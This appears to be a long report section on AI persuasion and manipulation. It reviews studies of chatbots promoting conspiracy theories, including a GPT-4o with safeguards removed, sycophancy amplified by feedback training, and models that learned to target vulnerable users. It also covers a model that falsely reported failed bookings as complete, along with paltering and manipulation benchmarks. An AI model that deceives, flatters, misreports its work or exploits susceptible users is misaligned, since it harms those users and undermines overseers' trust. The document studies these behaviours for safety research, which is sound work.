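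How much an advantage for truth would help the pupil depends on who talks to her. Suppose a skilled speaker can move a listener 10 points towards a true belief, on a scale from 0 to 100, but only 5 points towards a false one. If she hears an honest speaker and a liar of equal skill, she ends up about 5 points nearer the truth, or about 10 if both become twice as skilled. But someone who hears only the more skilled liar moves 10 points in the wrong direction instead of 5. So the advantage would make greater ability safer only if honest speakers had that ability too and reached the same listeners.

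Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) explain in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* why either truth or falsehood could be more persuasive. True claims tend to have more and better evidence, and people respond more to strong arguments than to weak ones. But a liar can invent whatever evidence would be most convincing.

### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

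Costello and colleagues asked American adults to describe a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. They kept only people who put the theory's chance of being true between 25 and 75 per cent, and randomly assigned each to a chatbot that argued either for the theory or against it. An automated fact-check rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant arguing for a falsehood.

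In the first study, 1,092 people talked to a version of GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, after the research organisation FAR.AI had removed almost all its safeguards. In the second, 814 people talked to the standard model. In both studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence, whichever side it argued. In the third study, with 818 people, the standard model had to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The researchers registered their plans for the first two studies in advance. They followed the second study's plan for the third but did not register the third separately, and they call its results exploratory.

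| Study | Rise in belief when the model argued for the theory | Fall in belief when it argued against | False claims when arguing for | False claims when arguing against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No safeguards, may invent evidence | 13.6 points | 12.1 points | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| 2. Standard model, may invent evidence | 11.9 points | 12.9 points | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| 3. Standard model, accurate arguments only | 4.6 points | 11.0 points | 5.9% | 4.0% |

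Neither side had a significant advantage on average in the first two studies. The two effects may still have differed, but the margins of error suggest that the case against the theories was at most about 1 point stronger in the first study and just under 4 points stronger in the second. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, since the standard model tried to argue for the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, as often as the altered one.

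Large changes in belief were more common in the direction of truth. In the first study, belief shifted by 40 points or more for 16 per cent of people who heard the case against their conspiracy theory and 7 per cent of those who heard the case for it. For someone who starts at 55, that means ending at 15 or at 95. If most of the harm comes from people who are nearly certain of a conspiracy theory, the arguments against the theories did better than the averages suggest. But the researchers compared large changes only after seeing the data.

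The participants rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and more informative than the arguments against them, and their trust in AI rose more after hearing the arguments in favor, so their own impressions gave them no warning.

The model also made false claims when it argued for the truth. In the first study, about one in eight of its claims against the theories was false. Someone who defines manipulation by the methods used could therefore object to both sides of the experiment.

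### What the instruction to be accurate changed

In the third study, the model lost most of its power to promote the theories but kept most of its power to argue against them. Similarly, the deceiver who could use only true labels could still mislead the learner, but only within a narrower range.

In an earlier draft, Costello and colleagues reported that the model failed to promote the theory in about 15 per cent of the conversations where it was supposed to. Often it began by making the case, then turned against the theory as it brought in accurate information. Belief fell by about 14 points in those conversations, which implies that it rose by roughly 8 points when the model did promote the theory. So perhaps half of the instruction's effect came from the model changing sides, and the other half from weaker arguments. This split is rough, partly because the model may have changed sides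 mainly on theories that had little to support them.

Much of the remaining effect looks like paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. Governments have sprayed chemicals from aircraft to make rain, for example. A model could mention this to someone who worries that the trails behind aeroplanes are chemicals ("chemtrails"), without adding that the trails are mostly condensed water. According to the earlier draft, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief by 8.2 points in the third study and 13.4 in the first. Paltering may not explain the whole effect, because those conversations still contained some false claims and may have concerned theories with more true facts to draw on. But paltering is hard to police, because a fact-checker who checks each statement separately will find nothing wrong.

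The experiments closely resemble the case of the man who taught the pupil on Monday and swindled her on Tuesday. Without retraining the standard model between the second and third studies, the researchers gave it a different goal, and it promoted falsehoods instead of correcting them. When they then restricted its means, it did so much less effectively. This supports the claim that one capability can serve either purpose, and it shows that restricting a model's means can hinder deception while weakening honest persuasion only slightly.

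The researchers did not vary how much the model knew about each participant, however. Whichever side it took, the model saw the participant's description of the theory and whatever she typed. The results therefore cannot show how much the persuasion depended on knowing her, or whether knowing less about people would have reduced the model's ability to mislead more than its ability to inform. The instruction also came from people who wanted the model to obey it. A propagandist would leave it out, and Costello and colleagues present the instruction as a proof of concept, not as protection against determined misuse.

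### Corrections and newer models

Everyone who had heard the case for a theory then learned that the AI might have misled them and talked to a second copy of GPT-4o that corrected the false claims. In the second study, one participant's confidence that the government spreads chemtrails to control behaviour rose from 49 to 99 per cent after the first conversation, then fell to 10 per cent after the correction. In the first study, the correction lowered belief by an average of 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the second study, belief ended an average of 3.2 points below where it had started.

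This is encouraging, but the conditions favored the correction. It came at once, the participants knew by then that someone had deceived them, and the second model could read the whole first conversation. The correction also came last, so a test of whether truth is more persuasive than falsehood would have to include people who heard the honest case first and the dishonest one second. Because the researchers rightly corrected the false beliefs straight away, nobody knows how long those beliefs would have lasted.

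In a fourth study, 1,272 people each talked to one of four models newer than GPT-4o: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 or OpenAI's GPT-5.2. The instructions again allowed the models to invent evidence. Across all the experiments, Costello and colleagues found no consistent advantage for truth in what people came to believe. But GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote a conspiracy theory. It probably had the ability, since it usually succeeded in the attitude-reversal experiment described in the opening section. Its refusals suggest that a developer can restrict the use of a capability without removing it, at least until someone removes the safeguards, as FAR.AI did with GPT-4o.

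Truth did have a clear advantage in what people said they would share. Before and after the conversation, participants wrote a social media post about their theory and estimated how likely they would be to publish it. The posts changed a great deal when participants heard the case against the theory, but little when they heard the case for it. Perhaps someone who moves from 55 to 65 per cent confidence is still not sure enough to defend a theory in public. The posts were hypothetical, so they are weaker evidence than what people actually publish.

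### Questions with a right answer

Conspiracy theories are an unusual kind of falsehood, because their supporters have often spent years collecting facts that seem to fit them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) instead used questions on subjects such as physics and probability. One question was when a sourdough starter that doubles in size every day reaches half its day-10 size. The correct answer is day 9, but many people are tempted to say day 5.

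In their first experiment, students answered 30 questions and then discussed five of them with OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which had instructions to argue for a particular answer. The last discussion covered a question the student had answered with little confidence, and the model always argued against the student's answer. It succeeded 82 per cent of the time when the answer it argued for was wrong and 76 per cent when that answer was right, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

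The result changed when people felt sure of their answers. In the fourth experiment, listeners were about 90 per cent confident on average, and the persuader was either GPT-5 or another participant. Human persuaders succeeded 65 per cent of the time when arguing for the right answer and 33 per cent when arguing for the wrong one. GPT-5 succeeded 78 and 63 per cent of the time respectively, a smaller gap that was not quite statistically significant. The experiment was too small to establish that truth helps human persuaders more than it helps AI.

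Combining the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that truth gives an AI persuader an advantage of about 1 percentage point with a listener who is 50 per cent confident, and about 17 points with one who is 90 per cent confident. Nearly all of this advantage arises because people who are confident and right are hard to persuade otherwise. The analysis was exploratory, but it could explain why Costello and colleagues found no average advantage, since they deliberately recruited people who were unsure.

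If this is right, much of truth's advantage comes from what the listener already knows, and a manipulator can avoid it by choosing a subject the listener knows little about. The pupil might resist a swindler who told her that half of 80 is 30, but her knowledge wouldn't protect her when he talked about next summer's share prices. People also tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know.

The human persuaders' own beliefs seem to have mattered too. When they argued for a wrong answer, they succeeded 43 per cent of the time if they had originally chosen that answer themselves, and 26 per cent if they had chosen the right one. A salesman who believes in worthless shares may therefore sell more of them than a swindler who understands the buyers equally well. These groups were small, and the difference may partly reflect how well people understood the questions.

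Some of truth's advantage over AI persuaders came from the models conceding when they were supposed to keep arguing. Over the four experiments, they conceded in 8 per cent of conversations in which they had to defend a wrong answer, but in only one of 1,467 in which they defended a right one. On the sourdough question, they conceded more than half the time when arguing for day 5. GPT-5 never conceded in 702 conversations. The researchers had by then dropped the most troublesome questions, but on the questions that remained, GPT-4.5 had still conceded in 4.6 per cent of conversations in which it defended a wrong answer. An advantage that depends on such concessions may disappear as models become better at following instructions.

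Models that were free to lie seldom relied on paltering alone. Of 3,563 conversations, including those with human persuaders, only 51 contained misleading statements but no false ones. People who read the conversations agreed less about which statements were misleading than about any other tactic. This suggests that a rule against lying would push a persuader towards paltering, which is harder to check.

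Other researchers had already found that AI could persuade people towards both truth and falsehood. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet competed with people who had a financial incentive to sway quiz takers. Claude was more persuasive than they were, raising quiz scores when it argued for right answers and lowering them when it argued for wrong ones.

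### Persuasiveness and accuracy

More recent models can persuade better than experts. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared several models with human persuaders in written conversations about ten British policy questions. The humans included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions, who chose the questions and spent an average of eight paid hours preparing. The AI still moved people's opinions 4.6 points further on a 100-point scale. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Professional fundraisers raised the average gift by about 7 pence compared with a conversation on an unrelated subject, while Claude Opus 4.6 raised it by about 21 pence.

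The AI's advantage in the policy conversations seems to come from how much it can say. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When the researchers limited it to the length and speed of a debater's messages, it made about 12 and did no better than coached debaters. Five to ten months later, its original effect of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, so the immediate effects of the conspiracy conversations might also have faded.

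These conversations were about policy positions, which are not simply true or false, so they do not test truth's advantage directly. But the claims made in support of a position can be false. Across the groups of human and AI persuaders, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims. Listeners were also poor at noticing inaccuracy, as the share of false claims they heard had almost no correlation with their sense that the other side had lied. However, the comparison included only 13 groups. Some of the models were also more accurate than the humans, so a persuasive system need not be inaccurate.

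Accuracy does tend to fall when developers try only to make a model more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 models in conversations with nearly 77,000 people. In one method, a second model predicted which of at least 12 possible replies would change the listener's mind most, and the system sent that reply. The heating program searched for a message to the caretaker in much the same way. Another method, telling the model to concentrate on facts and evidence, made it 27 per cent more persuasive than a basic instruction to persuade did. Where such methods made the models more persuasive, they also made them less accurate. Personal tailoring, which the next section discusses, added much less persuasive power.

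Asking a model for facts produces more false ones, possibly because a model that has to supply many claims runs out of well-supported ones. But honest persuasion doesn't require this loss of accuracy. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to be accurate, it reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 11.0 points instead of 12.9, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

### When listeners can check

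Listeners who can't tell true claims from false ones during a conversation might still learn which speakers to trust. Jones and colleagues tested this in their third experiment. An AI adviser gave wrong answers to four questions in a row, then tried to talk the student out of a correct answer that the student was very confident about. Hearing four bad arguments made students wary only if they also found out that the adviser had been wrong. The adviser succeeded 48 per cent of the time with students who had received no feedback, and 21 per cent of the time with those who had learned the correct answer after each question.

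Feedback also made an adviser with a good record more persuasive when it was wrong. Some students first got four right answers from the AI and then heard it argue for a wrong one. It persuaded 38 per cent of those who had received no feedback and 67 per cent of those who had seen that it was right each time. There were only about 50 students in each group, but the difference is large. The pupil is like the students who received feedback. She worked through the sum with 80 on Monday and saw for herself that her tutor was right, which gives her a good reason to believe him on Tuesday when he sells her the shares.

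## Can a system manipulate without a model of people, and can the model be removed?

Keeping models of people out of AI systems may do little to prevent manipulation. A system might learn to manipulate people without anyone teaching it psychology. Its knowledge of people might also be impossible to remove, or the system might relearn it from a short conversation.

### Tactics found by trial and error

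Suppose the pupil makes her usual mistake and tells an AI tutor that the price ends where it began. The tutor corrects her most of the time, but in one in five replies it tells her she is right. Pupils rate those replies more highly, and the developer trains the tutor to produce highly rated replies. The tutor will start agreeing with wrong answers more often, although nobody has told it why pupils like to hear that they are right.

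Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, work out how far this can go. Sycophancy here means endorsing a user's false belief, and RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a standard way of training chatbots on people's judgements. In an idealised version of that training, the new probability of each reply is proportional to

old probability × e^(β × reward)

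where β measures how hard the training pushes towards reward. Suppose agreeing with the pupil earns a reward of 1 and correcting her earns 0. The share of replies that agree with her then changes as follows.

| Before training | After, with β = 1 | After, with β = 4 | After, with β = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 40% | 93% | over 99% |
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 5% | 75% |
| 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

This kind of training can only reinforce tactics that the system already uses sometimes, but one reply in a thousand is enough if the training favors the tactic strongly. Human text contains most kinds of flattery and evasion, so a chatbot that learned to write from it will usually produce them occasionally before this training begins.

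Shapira and colleagues also measured how often the reward favours agreement. They used factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The researchers scored the replies with publicly available *reward models*, programs that predict what people will prefer. On roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions, agreement got the higher average score. When a chatbot chose the highest-scoring of several replies, it endorsed more errors on those questions and fewer on the rest.

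A penalty on agreement could stop the increase. In the tutor's case, the penalty would have to be exactly 1 to cancel the reward for agreeing. But the developer would need a program that reliably detects agreement, including agreement that a reply implies only by omission.

### Chatbots trained on their users' reactions

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) found that training on user ratings can lead a model to do worse things than agree with users. They started with an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that already had safety training. Other language models played the users who talked to it and rated its replies from 1 to 10. After each round, the researchers trained it towards the best-rated sixteenth of the conversations and away from the worst-rated sixteenth.

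Within a few rounds, the model was encouraging people to drink, gamble and steal. In another setting, a booking tool always failed, and users gave poor ratings when they heard about it. The model learned to say that the booking had gone through, and also to discourage users from booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. The researchers then used a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data. The lies about bookings stopped, but the model still learned to discourage users from booking, which is harder to notice.

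The researchers also tried a mixed population of users, who asked a chatbot therapist about problems such as smoking or overspending. Only 2 per cent of them rewarded encouragement, and the notes shown to the model described them as gullible or dependent. The model learned to encourage these users and give everyone else sensible advice.

These users were not real, and some settings deliberately favoured bad behaviour, so the experiment shows that such behaviour can occur but doesn't measure how often it does. Google's Gemma models, with up to 27 billion parameters, developed similar behaviour.

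*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) adds some evidence from real users. It describes how researchers at Meta trained a chatbot partly on heart emojis, which users put on about one message in a thousand, often to end a conversation warmly. In a live test with at least a million prompts for each version, the version that gave hearts the most weight received 28 per cent more of them than a version that ignored them. Its tone became bubblier, and its scores for helpfulness and safety fell. When the researchers optimised too strongly for hearts, the model began ending its replies with lines like "Bye! Sending Love!" These endings arose from training in the same way as the lies about bookings, though few people would call them manipulation.

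In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o three days after releasing it, because the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a new reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably contributed to this behaviour, along with other changes in the update. OpenAI had tested the update on a small number of users before releasing it, and they seemed to like it.

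A company might instead reward a chatbot for keeping people talking. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) suggests which tactics this could favour. In the logs, conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest, from either the user or the chatbot. They continued for more than 50 per cent longer after the chatbot misrepresented its sentience. These are correlations, and many of the users were very attached to their chatbots, so the messages may not have caused the extra length. If they did, rewarding longer conversations could teach a chatbot to send more of these messages.

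### Whether the training creates a listener model

A model given notes that call a user gullible has almost been told whom to exploit. Williams and colleagues therefore ran a version in which the notes distinguished the two kinds of user only by their favourite colour, red or blue. Only users who liked red rewarded encouragement. The model learned to target them faster than it had learned to target gullible users. The researchers suggest that safety training may have made the model more careful with users described as gullible.

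"People who like red approve of encouragement" predicts how people will respond, so it is a listener model, though a very crude one. It contains no psychology, and removing every psychology textbook from the training data would not have stopped a system from learning it. So manipulation does seem to need some information about what works on listeners, but a system can get that information from their ratings.

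Llama had already learned from human text what encouragement and excuses sound like, and the ratings only had to select among them, so the experiment does not show that a system can start from complete ignorance. The web software that tests different pages and keeps the one that sells most may have no information about people, but people who know a good deal about shoppers may have designed the pages.

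El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, come closer to measuring what a better model of the listener adds. They trained two small models to write sales pitches, election messages and social media posts for a simulated audience of 20 characters. With one method, they trained a model only on the messages that most of the audience preferred. With the other, they also trained it to predict what each of the 20 characters thought, which is practice in modelling listeners.

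The extra practice made the messages slightly more successful. In the election task, for example, the trained models beat the untrained ones 54.0 per cent of the time with it and 53.3 per cent without it. But it made little difference to the models' honesty. El and Zou checked for five kinds of problem, such as false product claims and disinformation, and on average each became about 1 percentage point more common with either method. The results varied a lot, and one model wrote less disinformation on social media after training. Both models already knew something about people, so the comparison tests the effect of additional knowledge.

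A system can persuade people without understanding minds very well. GPT-4o raised people's belief in conspiracy theories by about 12 points in Costello and colleagues' second study. Yet *GPT-4o Lacks Core Features of Theory of Mind* (Muchovej, Royka and colleagues, 2026) found that it has no consistent model of how mental states cause behaviour. It approximated human judgements on a simple task but failed a logically equivalent one, and its predictions of people's actions were often inconsistent with what it inferred about their thoughts. The title of *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (2026) suggests the same conclusion.

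Ackerman (2026), in *Selective Deficits in LLM Mental Self-Modeling in a Behavior-Based Test*, tested whether models can act on what someone else knows or believes, rather than just describe it. Reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, succeeded and readily used deception.

The listener model can also be separate from the system that talks to users. Meta's researchers trained a separate program to predict the hearts users would give. Across ten versions of the chatbot, its predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual change in hearts. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) describes a broader model of users, built from a platform's records of 2.5 million people and 636 million reactions. It uses a user's last 150 reactions to predict how she will respond to the next item. A system that trains on such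 predictions can learn what works before it interacts with anyone. Keeping knowledge of people out of that system would achieve little if the program that scores it can predict their reactions well.

### What facts about one person add

The pupil's school can keep a tutor from learning that she trusts round numbers, but he can still learn that many children do. The evidence on persuasion suggests that knowing facts about one person usually helps a persuader less than people fear.

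In their 2025 study of 19 models, Hackenburg and colleagues gave some of the models information about the person they were talking to. Depending on the method, this was the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, either alone or with nine further facts such as age and party. On average, the information moved opinions 0.43 points further on a 100-point scale, and no method added more than 1 point. Asking the models for facts and evidence moved opinions 2.29 points further, a 27 per cent gain. Each extra checkable claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion.

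Some psychological techniques did worse than a basic instruction to persuade. One was moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values. Shen and colleagues describe a related 2025 result by Sabour and colleagues, in which chatbots with only a hidden aim moved people towards harmful financial and emotional choices almost as effectively as chatbots that also used explicit psychological strategies.

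General knowledge of listeners did help. Hackenburg and colleagues trained a version of GPT-4o on more than 56,000 conversations and used it to pick the most persuasive reply. This made open models 2.32 points more persuasive, over five times the average gain from personal information. A small Llama model rose from about 6 points to 9, matching a 2024 version of GPT-4o. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points, perhaps because their candidate replies were too similar.

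A model without a profile still reads what the other person writes. GPT-4o was 41 per cent more persuasive in conversation than in a 200-word written message, and some of that advantage may come from answering the person's doubts, a kind of tailoring that a privacy setting cannot prevent. The rest may come from having room for more facts.

Other researchers have found more benefit from tailoring. According to Shen and colleagues, Matz and colleagues showed in 2024 that fitting an advertisement to someone's psychological traits can make it more persuasive on consumer, health and political subjects. Their advertisements were 100 to 200 words long, which leaves room for only a few points, so the choice of points matters. If a chatbot makes 25 points, almost anyone will probably find one that matters to them.

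Length cannot be the whole explanation, because tailoring had mixed results with political messages of about 200 words in a 2024 study by Hackenburg and Margetts, which Shen and colleagues also cite. The kind of information may also matter. Matz and colleagues used psychological traits, whereas the study of 19 models used mainly opinions and demographic facts. For example, a tutor who knew only the pupil's age and her parents' politics would not know that she trusts confident speakers.

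All these results are averages, which can hide a large effect on a few people. If personal facts added 20 points of persuasion for 2 per cent of listeners and nothing for anyone else, the average gain would be 0.4 points, almost exactly what Hackenburg and colleagues found. There is no sign that this happened in their study. But personal facts could still help someone who targets a few vulnerable people, such as the lender who looks for desperate gamblers at two in the morning.

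### Withholding facts about one person

Williams and colleagues tested a model without such facts by removing the notes and giving both kinds of user identical opening messages, so that the model could tell them apart only by talking to them. It still gave harmful replies in 75 per cent of conversations with the susceptible users and 20 per cent with the others. With equal numbers of each kind, nearly 48 conversations in 100 would include harmful replies, compared with 50 if the model had targeted people perfectly. Withholding the facts spared some susceptible users, but it also exposed people whom a better-informed model would not have targeted.

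OpenAI says that ChatGPT's memory of a user has made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it has no evidence of a general effect. European limits on targeting still let advertisers use whatever they know about people in general.

Withholding may work better during training. A developer can collect ratings from paid raters about whom the model knows nothing. Williams and colleagues point out that the model then can't learn to exploit a particular rater's quirks, though it can still learn tactics that work on raters on average. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that it would also help if someone other than the asker judged the answer, because people who hold a mistaken belief may prefer replies that repeat it. Neither measure limits what the AI tutor can learn about the pupil, so it would lose nothing it needs for teaching.

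### Taking out psychology in general

A developer who wants a model to know nothing about how people think could start by filtering its training data. The nearest analogy is filtering out material on weapons, but that material covers a limited set of technical subjects, whereas Kumar and Garrabrant conceded that even abstract puzzles reveal something about the people who wrote them. If the developer left out psychology textbooks and sales manuals, the data would still include novels in which people deceive each other. So even a very successful weapons filter would not show that a psychology filter could work.

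The alternative is *unlearning*, which means altering a trained model so that it loses some of what it knows. One way is to find the relevant part of the model and disable it, and researchers have made some progress in finding it. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) reports that probes can separately detect a model's representations of what a story character believes and of what is actually true, and that the model's behaviour seems to depend on these representations. This finding concerns story characters, not the model's own users.

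The model's representation of the character's belief also changes with details of wording that ought to make no difference, while its representation of the true state of affairs stays fairly stable. Someone who disabled the belief representation for one wording might therefore miss it for another. Both representations become more reliable as models get larger and better at following instructions, so ordinary improvements may strengthen what the developer is trying to remove.

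Researchers have also located signals connected with sycophancy in some models, and changed the models' behaviour by altering those signals. But the survey *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) concludes that these studies do not show that the signals are in the same place in every model. A developer might have to repeat the search for each new model.

Disabling the part of a system that models people could damage its other abilities. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) looked for the units in language models that matter most for *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what others believe and intend, and switched them off. In 13 models, this also impaired *entity tracking*, the ability to keep track of what has happened to the things in a story. It did less damage to reasoning by analogy. The paper's main argument is that theory of mind is closely linked to understanding what speakers mean beyond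 their literal words.

An AI tutor needs both of the abilities at risk. It has to keep track of a price that goes from 100 to 150 to 75, and it should notice that a pupil who says "I suppose so" is not convinced. Holmov and colleagues had a similar problem on a smaller scale when their edits to a model's representation of one user trait changed its answers about other traits more than a third of the time.

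Removal might not last either. In the experiment with favourite colours, a model learned which users to exploit from a few rounds of ratings. If a developer removed everything a chatbot knew about people and then trained it on users' ratings, it would start learning about people again. Even if the removal lasted, the chatbot could still make a large number of claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues found most persuasive.

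The prospects are better for a system that never learned from human text. A program that controls a school's heating could learn from temperatures and gas bills alone. It might still learn that turning the radiators down saves the most gas on Fridays, when the caretaker seldom overrides it, and exploit this without any model of the caretaker. But if the program can't send messages, no amount of training on gas bills will enable it to send him a false warning about the boiler.

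## Can an AI's aims be checked as reliably as its abilities?

Developers who cannot remove a chatbot's knowledge of people have to find out what it will do with that knowledge. A school hiring a mathematics tutor has a similar problem. It can test him on percentages and ask him to predict a pupil's mistakes. But no test will show whether he means to sell the pupil worthless shares, because a swindler would give the same answers as an honest man. The head teacher could sit in on his lessons, but a swindler would behave well while being watched.

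Tests of ability are easier to interpret than tests of aims because one clear success is usually enough. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026), the company's GPT-6 Astra model can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. If a model does this in a test, it has the ability. But a model that manipulates nobody in a test may have no inclination to, may not have met the kind of person it would manipulate, or may have recognised the test. Testers therefore have to infer its aims from its behaviour, written reasoning or internal activity.

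The main practical objection to relying on an AI's objectives is that they are hard to check. Garrabrant wanted to forbid AIs from thinking about people at all because he expected overseers to be able to detect such thinking but not to tell what it was for.

The contrast between checking abilities and checking aims is weaker for manipulation than for hacking, because the ability to manipulate is harder to test. A tester can let a model attack a copy of a computer system thousands of times and see whether it gets in. Testing whether a model can change people's minds requires human participants, and the tester cannot ethically do them serious harm.

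### Efficacy and propensity

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments with 10,101 people, using Google's Gemini 3 Pro. The experiments covered public policy, finance and health, each in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. They measured the model's *efficacy* (how far it changed people's beliefs or behaviour) separately from its *propensity* (how often it used manipulative tactics).

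Participants first gave a view on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, the question might be whether the police should use live facial recognition in public. In finance, people divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements, one more effective but riskier.

About a third of the participants then read cards that favoured one side. The others discussed the question with Gemini, which had a covert goal of winning them over to one side. With half of these people, Gemini also had instructions to use particular manipulative tactics. With the other half, it had only the covert goal and instructions not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone.

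The table covers the people who started on the opposite side from the cards or the model. It shows how many had switched sides by the end, calculated from the published counts.

| Subject | Read cards | Gemini, covert goal only | Gemini, told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Finance | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Health | 46% | 41% | 55% |

In policy and finance, Gemini did much better than the cards whichever instructions it was given. In health, it did significantly better only when told to manipulate. The health cards were unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. Participants also found Gemini more repetitive and less helpful on health, which Akbulut and colleagues think may be a side effect of its safeguards on medical topics.

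Participants could also act on their views, for example by giving up part of a bonus payment. Gemini had less effect on these actions. In the policy experiments, about 15 per cent of people who had talked to it donated to a fictitious campaign group, compared with 12 per cent of those who had read the cards, a difference that could be due to chance. In the finance experiments, 62 per cent of people who had talked to the manipulative version staked some of their bonus on their investment plan, compared with 60 per cent of those who had talked to the version with only a covert goal and 52 per cent of those who had read the cards. Both differences from the cards were statistically significant, but none of the effects on actions in the health experiments was statistically significant.

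To measure propensity, the researchers had another language model check Gemini's replies for eight tactics: appeals to guilt, appeals to fear, maligning other groups, casting doubt on the listener's sources, casting doubt on the listener's own perception, false promises, pressure to conform and false urgency. They did this only for public policy, where they had compared the model's verdicts with human ones. At least one tactic appeared in 30.3 per cent of replies when they told Gemini to manipulate, and in 8.8 per cent when they gave it only the covert goal, without asking it to manipulate.

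### Why the two measures can disagree

In the policy experiments, Gemini used manipulative tactics more than three times as often when told to, but the share of people who switched sides rose only from 46 to 49 per cent. With roughly 500 people in each group, the true difference could be from slightly negative to about 10 percentage points. Across the three subjects and four measures of belief and behaviour, the instruction to manipulate had a significantly larger effect in three of 12 comparisons, all concerning beliefs about finance or health.

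People were less likely to move towards Gemini's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to when it maligned other groups or cast doubt on their sources. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct them for the number of comparisons. Gemini may have used appeals to fear mainly with people who were already resisting.

This is a problem for anyone who wants to judge a model by its conduct alone, because the number of manipulative replies is a poor guide to how many minds a model will change. These results give a developer that cut the share of manipulative replies from 30 per cent to 9 little reason to expect the model to become much less influential. The cut would still be worthwhile if manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, as Akbulut and colleagues believe.

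A count also covers only the tactics on the list. This list omits flattery and paltering, so an AI tutor that praised every wrong answer could score zero. An appeal to fear counts only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so the checker has to know how great the danger is. For example, a program can't determine from the words "you will fail on Friday" whether the pupil is about to fail.

Efficacy is an equally poor guide to manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that Gemini may have done so well in finance partly because conversation helped people engage with the technical details. If so, some of the 62 per cent who switched sides may have learned something. A manipulator who frightened every pupil but convinced none would score close to zero on efficacy.

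Even as a measure of ability, efficacy depends heavily on where it is tested. Results in India differed significantly from those in the United Kingdom or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons. On health and policy, Indian participants were more likely to commit money, but their existing beliefs strengthened less. A developer therefore can't assume that a model's results with American voters will hold for Indian patients.

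Propensity also depended on the setting. With simulated participants, 64.5 per cent of Gemini's replies contained manipulative tactics under explicit instructions and 22.3 per cent with only a covert goal. Both rates were more than twice those with real people. The researchers think this is probably because simulated people converse differently. They could also prompt the model more aggressively when no real person would read its replies.

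The experiments used a single model, so they cannot show whether models that manipulate more often are generally more persuasive. They do show that instructions can change one measure a great deal and the other only slightly.

### Where developers draw the line

Google DeepMind (2025) introduced a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025. The April version in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) applies to a model with enough manipulative capability to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, if this could reasonably be expected to cause additional harm on a severe scale. Google calls the threshold exploratory and says it may change substantially. Google DeepMind (2026) describes the threshold and the Gemini experiments as part of the same work on misuse.

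A model that crosses the threshold can keep the ability the threshold measures, but Google requires safeguards and a written case that the remaining risk is acceptable. The safeguards may include further safety training, monitoring and action against users' accounts. This fits the view that a teacher and a manipulator can share a capability, because the test of ability determines when safeguards are needed and the safeguards restrict how people use the model. The April revision also recommends stronger protection against theft of such a model. Google stops short of more expensive security because it expects the harm to develop relatively slowly and thinks society can defend itself.

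By contrast, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, revised in April 2025, tracks three areas of dangerous capability, which no longer include persuasion. OpenAI said it would deal with persuasion through its *Model Spec*, limits on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations into misuse.

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the blogger thezvi objected that persuasion was no longer even on OpenAI's list of capabilities for further research. Thezvi considered including persuasion a strength of OpenAI's first framework that other companies' frameworks lacked. Google added its threshold five months later. Shyam Krishna of RAND Europe, quoted in Fortune (2025), was more neutral, and thought OpenAI might now be treating persuasion as a wider issue for society and regulators.

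In May 2026, OpenAI brought manipulation back in a second framework, published to explain how it meets legal requirements in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). The *Frontier Governance Framework* lists harmful manipulation as one of four systemic risks. It sets three tiers of capability for each of the others, which are hacking, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control, but none for manipulation. OpenAI says that its approach to manipulation is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may suit this risk better than testing before it. The *Preparedness Framework* remains the basis of OpenAI's approach to the most serious risks, and in August the company announced that it would revise that framework.

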